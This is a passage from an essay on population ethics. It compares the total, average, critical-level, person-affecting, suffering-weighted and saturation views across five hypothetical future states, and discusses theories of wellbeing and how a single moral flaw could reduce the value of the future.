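The best-known objection to the total view is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. The view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Eighty quadrillion beings at +0.01 would match the reference best's 800 trillion a year, and one more would make their world better. MacAskill describes a harsher version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also contains any number of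 terrible lives. For example, a trillion beings at -100 and a hundred quadrillion at +0.01 have a total of 900 trillion, also more than the reference best.

Defenders of the total view reply that the conclusion is hard to avoid. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox reaches it in small steps, each of which looks reasonable:

1. Start with 10 billion people at +80.
2. Raise them all to +81, and add 100 billion people at +1. Everyone who already existed is better off, and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this seems no worse.
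3. Now put all 110 billion people at +9. The total, the average and equality all go up, so this seems better.

It follows that 110 billion people at +9 are better than 10 billion at +80. Repeating the steps with larger additions leads to the conclusion that a large enough population at +0.01 is also better than 10 billion at +80. To avoid this conclusion, we have to reject one of the steps or make the implausible claim that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

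Another reply is that our intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Someone who can't feel the difference between those numbers probably can't feel how much eighty quadrillion slightly good lives add up to. This weakens the objection, but it doesn't explain why so many people still find the conclusion repugnant after doing the multiplication.

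### The average view

On the average view, a state is as good as the average life in it. Common-sense utopia scores 80 and the vast mixed civilisation 8.9. The contented subjects score 20 if only felt happiness counts, which also puts them ahead of the mixed civilisation. The reference best ties with common-sense utopia, because having a hundred times as many people doesn't change the average.

This view is appealing because it puts the quality of lives first and rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. It rejects step 2 above because that step lowers the average from 80 to about 8.3.

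The view gives the empty future no natural value, because an average over zero people is undefined, so we can't use it to judge whether the permanent dictatorship is better than extinction. We could count an empty world as 0, but nothing in the view requires this.

The average view also has worse implications than the one it avoids. If ten people live at -100, adding an eleventh at -90 raises the average, so the view counts as an improvement a change that only creates another person in agony. Or suppose the average in common-sense utopia is +80, and we must add either one person at -100 or ten people at +60. The tormented person is 180 points below the average, while the ten happy people are each 20 points below it, or 200 in total. On the average view, we should add the tormented person, because that lowers the average less.

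Variable value views are a compromise between the total and average views. In a small population, an extra person counts for almost as much as on the total view. Each extra person adds less than the one before, and in a very large population only the average matters. Persistent states usually have very large populations, so these views often share the average view's problems when applied to them.

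### Critical levels and the sadistic conclusion

On a critical-level view, adding someone improves the world only if their wellbeing is above c. This makes c the higher of Broome's two zeros, the neutral level for existence. If c is 3, each life at +0.01 counts as a loss, so no number of them can outweigh good lives. Step 2 of the paradox now makes the world worse, reducing its value from 770 billion to 580 billion. The view is also separable, so the Egyptians don't affect the comparison.

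Its worst implication is that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion. With c at 3, adding one person at -10 lowers the value of the world by 13, while adding fourteen people at +2 lowers it by 14. On this view, we should therefore prefer to create the one person in misery.

A defender might say that lives at +2 are worth continuing but were not worth starting. That explains why adding them is no improvement, but not why adding enough of them is worse than creating someone who suffers. Lowering c to 0.1 helps, since the only lives worth living that then count as losses are those between 0 and 0.1. But a vast number of lives at +0.11 can then outweigh the reference best, which is hardly less repugnant than the original conclusion.

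Among the five cases, the permanent dictatorship becomes worse than nothing once c exceeds 2. The vast mixed civilisation becomes worse than common-sense utopia when c reaches about 8.2, and worse than nothing once c exceeds 8.9. When c is 10, the mixed civilisation is far worse than the dictatorship, mainly because it is so much larger.

These figures treat c as an amount per year, but critical levels actually apply to whole lives, which matters if lifespans differ. Suppose a life must contain 300 points of wellbeing to be worth adding. If everyone lives for 100 years, this is the same as setting c at 3 a year, and the mixed civilisation is well above the critical level. If its digital inhabitants run for only 20 years each, they average 178 points per life, and the whole civilisation is worse than nothing. The total view would give both versions the same score. Anyone who uses a critical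 level therefore needs to know how long the lives are. For digital minds that can be copied, paused and restarted, it may not be clear where one life ends and the next begins.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Caviola and colleagues explain that this neutrality follows if one outcome can be better for you than another only when you exist in both. On that assumption, nobody benefits from being created, so adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse.

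The strictest version compares two states by adding up the gains and losses of everyone who exists in both. It ignores everyone else, including people with terrible lives, and hardly anyone can accept that. Many who like the idea therefore adopt the asymmetry, the view that adding happy people is neutral but adding unhappy people is bad. The formula then also subtracts the suffering of people who exist in only one of the states. One defence is that being created with a bad life can be worse for you than never existing, although being created with a good life can't be better for you. Caviola and colleagues credit Jacob Nebel with showing that this arbitrary-sounding claim is more defensible than it looks.

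The intuition is strong in everyday cases. Most people don't think a couple wrongs anyone by having no children, however happy the children would have been, but they do think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony.

These views give strange results for persistent states, because almost everyone who will live in one has yet to be born, and which people are born depends on which state comes about. Common-sense utopia and the permanent dictatorship would share almost no inhabitants, so on the strict version neither is better than the other. If we add the asymmetry, both count as 0, as does the empty future, while the vast mixed civilisation counts as -10 trillion because of its hundred billion sufferers. These views are therefore of little help in choosing between a wonderful civilisation and a miserable dictatorship.

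Its defenders can reply that we have other reasons to keep humanity going. Mogensen points to work by Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick, who look for such reasons outside population ethics. But those reasons would have to explain why utopia is better than dictatorship as well as why survival is better than extinction. Broome's argument against a neutral range, which we discussed when choosing a zero point, also still applies.

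### Giving suffering extra weight

We could instead keep the total view and count suffering w times as heavily as happiness. Beings in the vast mixed civilisation average 9.9 points of happiness and 1 point of suffering a year, so the value per being is 9.9 - w. The civilisation is better than common-sense utopia while w is below 9.1, and worse than nothing once w exceeds 9.9. The weight doesn't change the scores of the other four cases, because nobody in them has a life below zero.

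Prioritarian views have a similar effect. A one-point gain counts for more if it goes to someone badly off, because f is steeper at low levels of wellbeing. The suffering-weighted view is the special case in which f has a slope of w below zero and 1 above it.

| View | Empty future | Permanent dictatorship | Contented subjects | Common-sense utopia | Vast mixed civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
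| Total | 0 | 20 billion | 200 or 10 billion | 8 trillion | 89 trillion |
| Average | undefined | 2 | 20 or 1 | 80 | 8.9 |
| Critical level, c = 3 | 0 | -10 billion | 170 or -20 billion | 7.7 trillion | 59 trillion |
| Critical level, c = 10 | 0 | -80 billion | 100 or -90 billion | 7 trillion | -11 trillion |
| Suffering-weighted, w = 10 | 0 | 20 billion | 200 or 10 billion | 8 trillion | -1 trillion |
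| Asymmetry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -10 trillion |

The argument for giving suffering extra weight is that the worst suffering seems far worse than the greatest happiness is good. Few people would accept an hour of the worst torture for an hour of the greatest bliss. Vinding argues in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* that imposing extreme suffering to produce extreme pleasure is far worse than imposing a very unpleasant experience to produce a very pleasant one. A defender of equal weights can answer that torture is more intense than any pleasure we know. If so, it should already have a larger negative score, and multiplying that score by w counts the extra intensity twice.

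### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

However large the weight w on suffering is, enough happiness can outweigh any amount of torture. Some people think this is wrong. The most extreme alternative is classical negative utilitarianism, which says that only suffering counts. It implies that the best thing would be to end all sentient life at once, and most philosophers treat this implication as a decisive objection to the view.

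Mogensen examines a more moderate view, lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. On this view, happiness can make up for ordinary suffering, but some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, no matter how many wonderful lives come with it. If a life at -100 is below the threshold, the vast mixed civilisation is worse than an empty world, and it would still be worse if only one of its ten trillion beings had such a life.

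He shows that the view follows from premises many people accept, though he doesn't claim that it is true. One premise is that some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living. The other is that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any set of good ones. He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, and that separability holds.

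The argument has two stages:

1. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than, say, a million slightly bad ones. By separability, two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and so on for any number. This contradicts the first premise. A single tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
2. Take any set of good lives. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh it. One tortured life is worse than all of those, so it outweighs the good lives too.

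One could try to support the conclusion with Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, in which the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the way the city uses the child. Leaving doesn't help the child, so it makes little sense as an attempt to improve the world. When he instead imagines a child suffering in a distant country, whom we could save only by destroying the happiness of Omelas, his intuition disappears.

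The main problem with the conclusion is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since a long future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. To avoid this, one could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it, or give up the assumption that all populations are comparable. But a weaker version of the conclusion would still follow, on which some fixed number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs everything else. Mogensen points out that ten billion is tiny next to one estimate of the expected number of future people, 10²⁸.

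That leaves the two main premises. If we reject the first, the natural alternative is the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that ten billion people in agony are better than a vast number whose lives fall just short of being worth living. The total view already implies this. Ten billion people at -100 have the same total welfare as ten trillion at -0.1, so adding one more mildly unhappy person to the larger population makes it worse. Giving suffering a finite extra weight doesn't change this, because it multiplies both totals by the same factor.

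Rejecting the second premise means accepting that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. Lexical total utilitarianism makes this precise by giving each life two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and another for more trivial goods and bads. In its simplest form, the second score matters only when two outcomes have equal totals on the first. Slightly bad lives score 0 on the first, so no number of them can outweigh a deeply good life.

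This could matter today. The world has about 20 billion chickens at any one time and perhaps 10,000 trillion ants. If their lives are slightly bad and the second premise is true, they could outweigh all human happiness. If the premise is false, they may not be able to. But rejecting the premise doesn't show that the mixed civilisation is good, because its sufferers are far below zero, at -100. They probably have large negative scores for what is deep and important, so whether the civilisation is good would depend on whether the modest lives at +10 contain enough of the deep goods to make up for this.

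### What people say when researchers ask them

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants to find out which of these views ordinary people hold. In one, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some with feelings like falling in love and others with feelings like being tortured. On average, they said about 76% of the people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. Those who were asked about happy and unhappy periods within each life gave almost the same answer, 75%.

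This may only show that torture seems more intense than falling in love. The researchers therefore told another 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that the people experiencing them would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average answer fell to 62% for a population and 60% for a life, which implies a w of about 1.5. The most common answer was 51%, the answer the total view implies.

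Another of the experiments suggests that we shouldn't put that weight into our formula and conclude that the mixed civilisation comfortably passes. In it, 356 people were given a scale on which -100 was the worst suffering imaginable and +1 was very mild happiness. On average, they said that 82% of a population would have to be mildly happy to make up for the rest being extremely unhappy. If they took "extremely" and "mildly" to mean those points on the scale, the total view would require more than 99%. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, they asked for 62%, though just over 1% would be enough on the total view. They seem to have considered how many people were happy or unhappy much more than how intensely, so a weight that we infer from their answers may not reflect how much they think suffering matters.

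The experiments also tested the asymmetry by asking 157 participants about adding one person to a world of a million people at happiness level 0. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 5.06 for adding someone at +100 and 3.08 for adding someone at -100, so they thought adding a happy person was about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad. They rated adding someone at 0 slightly above neutral, at 4.23. These results count against the claim that neutrality is common sense, but they don't show whether people have a duty to create happy lives.

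In the last set of experiments, participants preferred both higher totals and higher averages. They even judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. But when the researchers prompted them to reflect, they preferred the better total more strongly.

Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praises the study's statistical analysis but warns that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys and that some of the results seem contradictory: people weighed suffering more heavily in a fixed population, for example, but not when adding someone new. Reinstein, who summarised two reviews of the paper, calls it a strong start that needs follow-up. The surveys provide some evidence about which conclusions people find repugnant, but they can't establish which population view is true, especially since the participants' answers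 don't fit any single view.

### Why everyone else matters on the average view

We have applied the average view to each state as if nobody had lived before it and nobody lived anywhere else. If we include everyone who exists at any time or place, the view can give completely different results. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) study this effect in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They use the term "background population" for the people and animals who will exist whatever we do.

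Suppose the background population has N members with an average wellbeing of z, and we add n people at x. The overall average changes by

n(x - z) / (N + n)

If N is much larger than n, the denominator barely depends on our choice. The change is then almost proportional to n(x - z), which is the critical-level formula with c equal to z. So the average view, though meant to ignore population size, ranks larger populations higher as long as their members are better off than the background population. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable value views approach the same critical-level view, and that several egalitarian views come to resemble prioritarian ones.

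One example of the result is a choice between raising ten billion people from +1 to +1.5 and ensuring that 10¹⁷ future people exist at +2. On the average view, the second option is only about twice as valuable as the first if there is no background population. With a background of 10¹³ beings at 0, it is 4,000 times as valuable, and with 10²⁰ it is 40 million times as valuable, which is almost exactly what the critical-level view implies.

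The real background population may be large enough. If 100 billion mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and a tenth of them died each year, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived. Counting all vertebrates over the last 500 million years raises the total to about 5 × 10²⁰ animals.

This can reverse the average view's ranking of our cases. If the background averages 0, and lives and states last equally long in both cases, the vast mixed civilisation ranks above common-sense utopia once the background is about 9% as large as the civilisation's own population over its whole history. If its members live for 100 years and it lasts a million years, that population will be 10¹⁷, and past mammals alone are more than enough to reach 9%. If it lasts a billion years, the population will be 10²⁰, and we would need to count the other vertebrates too. The average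 view therefore ranks the two cases as the total view does, unless the civilisation lasts so long that its population is far larger than the background.

One objection is that a mouse shouldn't count as much as a person. Tarsney and Thomas try weighting mammals by lifespan and by number of cortical neurons, of which humans have about 2,875 times as many as mice. This shrinks the background population to about 2.3 × 10¹³, which is still over a thousand times the present human population but too small to reverse our ranking, even if the civilisation lasts only a million years.

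Someone could also average only over the people our choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this makes people with the same values work against each other. Suppose Alice can create either one person with welfare 0 now or one person with welfare -1 later. Bob will then create either three people at +5 or one at +6. Each of them averages only over people in their own future. If Alice creates the person at 0, that life will be over when Bob chooses, so he creates one person at +6, and Alice gets an average of 3. If she creates the person at -1, Bob has to include that person in his average, so he creates the three people at +5, and the average is 3.5. Alice therefore creates the person at -1, although both she and Bob would prefer the person at 0 and the three at +5 to this outcome.

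We know much less about how well off the background population is. If it is mostly small animals with short lives, z is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, so the average view would behave much like the total view. If it is mostly advanced alien civilisations, z could be very high or very low. If z is very high, even common-sense utopia might lower the average and so, on the average view, make the universe worse. The value of our future would then depend on the happiness of aliens we will never meet, which is Parfit's point about Egypt on a larger scale.

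### The Saturation View

Apart from average-type views, all the views in our table imply that the best future contains as many copies as possible of whichever life produces the most wellbeing from the available resources. Average-type views don't rank this future above smaller worlds made up of the same life. MacAskill calls this the Monoculture Problem. He thinks a world with a wide range of excellent lives is better than one of the same size in which everyone lives the same excellent life, even if that life is slightly better than the others. *The Saturation View*, a first draft based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, builds a population view around this idea.

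Imagine a map on which each point is a type of experience and similar types are close together. Every good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it. The first few make an area much brighter, but further near-copies add less and less, and the brightness can never pass a ceiling. Bad experiences light up a second map in the same way. The value of a world is the total brightness of the first map minus that of the second:

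V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds - ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

Here s is a point on the map, I⁺ and I⁻ are the amounts of happiness and suffering near it, φ is the curve that levels off, and C is the most value that point can contribute.

In a simplified version, the map is a grid of nine squares, and an amount I gives a square a brightness of φ(I) = I/(I + 1). An amount of 1 gives 0.5 and an amount of 3 gives 0.75, but the brightness never reaches 1. A single type of experience can light up at most six squares, so a world full of copies is always worth less than 6, while the value of a varied world can get arbitrarily close to 9.

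MacAskill avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the map, so no number of them can match a varied world of wonderful ones. On this view, the Mere Addition Paradox fails at step 3, because making everyone's life barely good would also destroy variety.

The view also puts a ceiling on how good a world can be. This prevents fanaticism, which means giving up a guaranteed good outcome for a tiny chance of a vastly better one. If common-sense utopia reaches 5% of the ceiling, a 2% chance of any other world, with extinction otherwise, can't be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. On the total view, a 2% chance of the reference best, with extinction otherwise, was better than that guarantee.

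Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that MacAskill's map is calibrated to its makers' intuitions, not to independent facts. MacAskill largely accepts this but offers some independent support for the map. He suggests that a bike ride can be barely enjoyable but a flash of creative insight can't be, so wonderful experiences may really be more varied than barely good ones. The argument is weaker for whole lives, because a life of great joys and great miseries can contain every kind of experience and still be barely worth living overall. MacAskill accepts that a vast number of such lives could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

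Another drawback of the view is that raising everyone's wellbeing can make the world worse if it makes their lives more alike. Two worlds with the same number of people at each level of wellbeing can also differ in value. And the view isn't separable, meaning that the value a life adds can depend on which other lives exist, although MacAskill argues that lives far apart on the map hardly affect each other's value. He thinks it would be reasonable to prefer creating something new if a perfect copy of ancient Egypt had already existed trillions of times.

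He thinks the strongest objection concerns suffering. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then in a world that already contains enough torture, more torture of a similar kind makes the world almost no worse. Adding a huge amount of it could then be worthwhile for the sake of one barely good life, even though the victims' pain is just as bad for them as it would be if nobody else had ever felt it. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter gives an extreme example in which both areas of the map are already full, and it could be good to send infinitely many people from bliss to torment so that one person can eat an M&M.

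MacAskill could let suffering add up without limit, but then fanaticism returns, because even a tiny chance of enough extra suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia. He argues that once we take uncertainty into account, any view with a limit on how bad things can get will have implications like giving extra suffering very little weight. That seems right, but it may be a reason to doubt such limits rather than to accept those implications.

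He suggests easing the problem by making the curve almost straight until there are perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies. The problem would then arise only in very unusual worlds, though he accepts that it would remain in principle. Our five cases have far fewer beings, at most ten trillion alive at a time, so their scores would be almost the same as on the total view, and the vast mixed civilisation would still beat common-sense utopia. If the curve flattened much sooner, the ranking could change, depending on how varied the lives are. For instance, if the hundred billion sufferers were copies of one tormented program, their suffering would count for less than if each suffered in a different way.

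## What else counts, and how much one flaw costs

All the population views start from scores for how well each life goes. The contented subjects have two scores, +20 and +1, so we have to decide what wellbeing is before we can add up their lives.

### Are the contented subjects well off?

Hedonism gives the contented subjects +20, because it counts only pleasure and pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your ever knowing that they weren't real. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) makes the test stricter by asking you to imagine that you are the last person alive, so that no duty to others could keep you out. If plugging in would still be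 bad for you, something besides experience must affect how well your life goes. The contented subjects live in the real world, but their rulers have arranged for them to feel satisfied with whatever happens to them.

Hedonists can explain this intuition without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who lose themselves in reading or games. We may therefore be happier if we believe that such activities matter in themselves, even if they don't. This explanation gives us a reason to trust the intuition less, without supporting hedonism itself.

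A different problem becomes serious once somebody can design minds. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version of hedonism, a pleasure's value depends only on its intensity and duration. An oyster with very faint pleasures would then have a better life than any human if it lived long enough. This is the Repugnant Conclusion within a single life. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. But if reading Shakespeare counts for more because it is nobler, then nobility seems to matter as well as pleasure.

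Preference-satisfaction views, also called desire theories, hold that you are better off when your desires are fulfilled, whether or not you feel satisfied. On these views, a subject who wants her ruler to care about her is worse off if he doesn't, however contented she feels. But rulers could avoid this by giving their subjects only desires that the regime actually fulfils.

Philosophers have refined these views in ways that might help:

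- **Adding up all the desires in a life.** Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you crave it every morning, and which you can always get. Counting fulfilled desires makes addiction look like a benefit. The rulers do something similar if they instil a wish to obey and then grant it daily.
- **Giving priority to desires about your life as a whole.** You would prefer not to be an addict, so this handles the drug. It doesn't handle the contented subjects, who also approve of their lives as a whole.
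- **Counting only the desires you would have if you knew all the facts.** An orphan raised in a monastery may choose to remain a monk only because he can't imagine being a cook or a gardener. If the subjects approve of the regime out of similar ignorance, their approval no longer counts.

Even the informed-desire view fails if the rulers have engineered their subjects deeply enough. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. The view implies that counting grass is the best life for her. It also implies that a subject's contentment is good for them if they would still love the regime after learning everything about it.

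A more general objection is that desire theories get the explanation backwards, since we want friendship and knowledge because they are good. On objective-list views, which avoid this objection, such things benefit you whether or not you want or enjoy them. The contented subjects get their +1 on these views. Critics find the views elitist, since something could be good for you even if you don't care about it. On a hybrid view, which is meant to answer this criticism, the goods on the list benefit you only if you also enjoy or want them.

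Oddly, the hybrid view implies that freeing the contented subjects would not benefit them, because they don't want to be free. The mistake was to create people like that, and it is hard to name anyone who is worse off because of it.

The dispute makes little difference to how case 3 compares with the reference best, because ten billion people are too few to score highly on the total view either way. It would matter much more in a larger state. Ten trillion contented subjects would score 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale if only felt happiness counted, and 0.0125 if autonomy and knowledge counted too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a civilisation could err in either direction. It might fill space with blissful "happiness machines" and miss almost everything that matters, or support rich lives of striving and friendship with resources that could have produced far more happiness.

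### Whose wellbeing counts

A being has moral standing if what happens to it matters for its own sake. Most philosophers think a single account of wellbeing applies to every being whose life can go well or badly, which includes other animals and might include AI systems. But we can't work out from that account alone which beings these are, or how much weight to give them.

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, shows how much can depend on how we weigh consciousness. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is one hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people a year. If instead every being above some threshold of consciousness has full rights, and pigs are above it, this is as bad as killing a hundred million people a year.

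Suppose the digital minds in the vast mixed civilisation feel nothing, and make up the same share of the fortunate beings as of the sufferers. If that share is more than about 91%, the civilisation's true total is below that of common-sense utopia. But if all the sufferers and none of the fortunate beings are digital, then nobody in the civilisation has a bad life, and the total rises from 89 trillion a year to 99 trillion.

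Giving digital beings too few rights or too many could be disastrous. Treating feeling beings as software invites abuse, but if a society gives them full voting rights, they may soon outnumber everyone else and control the government. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that this would be a near-total loss on views that treat human values as distinctively important. They also suggest that owning a digital being could be wrong even if it enjoys its work, and that switching it off could count as a death. A score for how the being feels would leave out both concerns.

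### Goods that are not wellbeing

Welfarism is the view that nothing ultimately matters except how well lives go. One way to test it is to imagine a world containing only a beautiful Vermeer painting. If this world is better than an empty one, welfarism is false. Many people doubt that a painting nobody sees has any value, but there are other candidates for goods beyond wellbeing.

**Equality.** In the vast mixed civilisation, the unluckiest 1% are 110 points below everyone else. If inequality is bad in itself, this state is worse than its total suggests. But then lowering the other 99% to -100 would make the state better in one respect, although nobody would benefit. Many egalitarians reply that they really care about the worst off, whom a prioritarian view already takes into account.

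**Justice.** Some people think wrongdoers should get the punishment they deserve even if it benefits nobody, a view welfarists can't accept. Others think rights matter apart from the wellbeing they protect. On this view, the permanent dictatorship is worse than its +2 implies, because it denies people their right to a say in how they are governed.

**Diversity.** The reference best may contain ten trillion near-copies of one excellent life. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's Saturation View, or who thinks variety is good in itself, would rate it lower for this.

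**Nature.** On some environmentalist views, it is best to leave most of the universe alone as a nature reserve. Common-sense utopia, with its restored Earth, might then be better than a reference best that covers a thousand planets with cities. Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would consider the reserve a waste.

**Autonomy** can count as part of wellbeing or as a separate good, but we should not count it twice. The contented subjects' score is already 19 points lower because they lack autonomy and knowledge, so anyone who marks their world down further needs another reason, such as injustice.

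### Wrongs that hardly anyone notices

All of these are ways for a future to have a serious flaw that its inhabitants don't see. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that one such flaw could cost most of the value of the future. Their argument has three premises:

1. Most past societies contained grave wrongs that few people noticed.
2. A rich and free future could contain such wrongs too.
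3. One of them may be enough to lose most of the achievable value.

They conclude that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of possible futures.

Williams defends the first premise by pointing out that almost every society we know of oppressed people on the basis of race, sex, religion or birth, started unnecessary wars, or tortured prisoners, and that many of those responsible sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. One could reply that some generation has to be the first to get everything right. Williams answers that such a generation's parents will probably have got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. He admits that he isn't a historian and that his account of the wrongdoers' sincerity is largely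 an impression, but the pattern is hard to dispute.

His second argument also supports the premise about the future. Suppose you are 95% sure of each of 15 independent moral claims, such as that your country's prisons are not a moral catastrophe. The probability that you are right about all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Williams thinks this is too optimistic, because a real list would be longer and would include many pairs of opposite mistakes, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. But moral errors often have a common cause. If the same prejudice causes several of them, a society without it may avoid them all, and the chance of getting everything right is higher than it would be if the errors were independent.

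Greater wealth might also remove most of the wrongs we see today. Someone with chronic pain may have a poor life now but be very close to an excellent one if a cure is about to arrive, and the world's poverty could be similar. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this possibility, but list many choices that wealth doesn't settle. A society would still have to decide whether distant star systems should go to whoever arrives first or to everyone in equal shares, including people who would waste them. It would also have to decide how much suffering to tolerate for the sake of freedom. It might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban recreational drugs, or care too little about its descendants. If it discounted wellbeing by 2% a year, all the years more than four centuries away would together count for less than one week of the present.

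There is often no safe option that most moral views agree on. People might still find the right answers if they try, but that depends on how well a society can correct its values, which is the subject of the next section.

The third premise doesn't follow from the other two. For Williams, a moral catastrophe is serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the phrase for a large loss of value, whether or not anyone is to blame. On the gamble test, a flaw removes more than half of a world's value only if a coin toss between the flawless version and extinction would be better than keeping the flawed version for certain. You can think that mass imprisonment is a catastrophe without preferring the coin toss. To show that one flaw can remove that much value, Moorhouse and MacAskill need an account of how different goods combine.

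### Value as a product

They suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × ... × xₙ

A low score on any one factor then makes the whole product low. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

The total view already works like this, because total wellbeing is the number of lives multiplied by their average wellbeing. Common-sense utopia has 1% as many people as the reference best and the same average wellbeing, so it scores 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The permanent dictatorship has 0.1% as many people and 2.5% of the average wellbeing, so it scores 0.001 × 0.025 = 0.000025.

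To see what this implies for futures in general, suppose there are five independent factors, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so the expected value of the future is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th about 0.48. If we take the best feasible future to be at the 99.99th percentile, as they do elsewhere in the essay, it is worth about 0.64. Only around 0.6% of futures would then be worth at least half that, and so count as mostly great.

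These numbers depend heavily on the factors being independent. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) summarises the essay for an online forum. In the discussion there, Moorhouse, whose username is finm, remarks that making the factors more correlated can greatly increase the expected value of the future without improving any factor on average. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the expected value rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and about 13% of futures are mostly great. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about animals too.

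The number of factors also matters. Carl Shulman objects in the same discussion that if value is the product of very many factors, later generations will still get plenty of them wrong whatever we improve. A tenfold improvement might then only raise the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum, which is a tiny gain. MacAskill replies that this is right for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. In the five-factor model, perfecting one factor doubles the expected value to about 0.06, a substantial gain.

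The factors also may not all multiply. On the total view, a large population has no value if its members' lives have none, so population size and quality of life do multiply. But someone who values wild nature for its own sake won't think a forest is worthless because nobody happy lives near it, so for them the values of nature and happiness add. If five goods each contributed up to a fifth of the total, complete failure on one would reduce the total by at most 20%.

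In an intermediate version of the model, every factor ranges from 0.5 to 1, so a single flaw can remove at most half of the value, and the expected value is 0.75⁵, or 0.24. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication by comparing a world to a person who has everything except good mental health. They argue that severe depression may bring this person closer to an average life than to an exceptionally good one. That seems right, but it supports the intermediate version, because it would be strange to say that the person had lost 97% of what makes a life good.

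Another objection is that the factors can't go below zero, although some futures would be worse than extinction. We could let the factor for average wellbeing range from -1 to 1. If the factors are independent, the expected value of the future is then zero, and improving the other four doesn't raise it. A larger population, for example, would make good futures better and bad futures worse by the same amount. This is a serious problem for using the model to estimate expected value. But this change doesn't make mostly-great futures any easier to reach, because it moves some of the probability from mediocre futures to terrible ones.

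### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument doesn't rely on the product model. They ask which moral views are easygoing, meaning that many likely futures come close to the best feasible one, and which are fussy, meaning that few do. To make this precise, they consider the futures in which humanity survives and people try no harder than today to bring about whatever is best. If a view implies that under 1% of these are mostly great, it is clearly fussy.

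A view is bounded if it puts a ceiling on how good a world can be, and unbounded if it doesn't. The total view is unbounded. Under it, doubling the resources available for good lives roughly doubles the value that a civilisation could produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views linear and argue that they are fussy in two ways.

Scale also counts. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Our reference best has just ten trillion beings, which makes it a very modest stand-in for the best possible future, and a score of 0.01 for common-sense utopia is therefore generous.

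The other is how the resources are used. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the best uses probably produce far more value than almost all the others, just as a few cities are far larger than the rest. As evidence, they cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they accept that he was probably exaggerating. They also mention a survey in which over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Reports of intensity are weak evidence about value, and even weaker evidence about minds that don't exist yet. But the argument depends only on the fairly weak claim that most ways a civilisation might use a galaxy are less than half as good as the best way.

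### What happens if value has a ceiling

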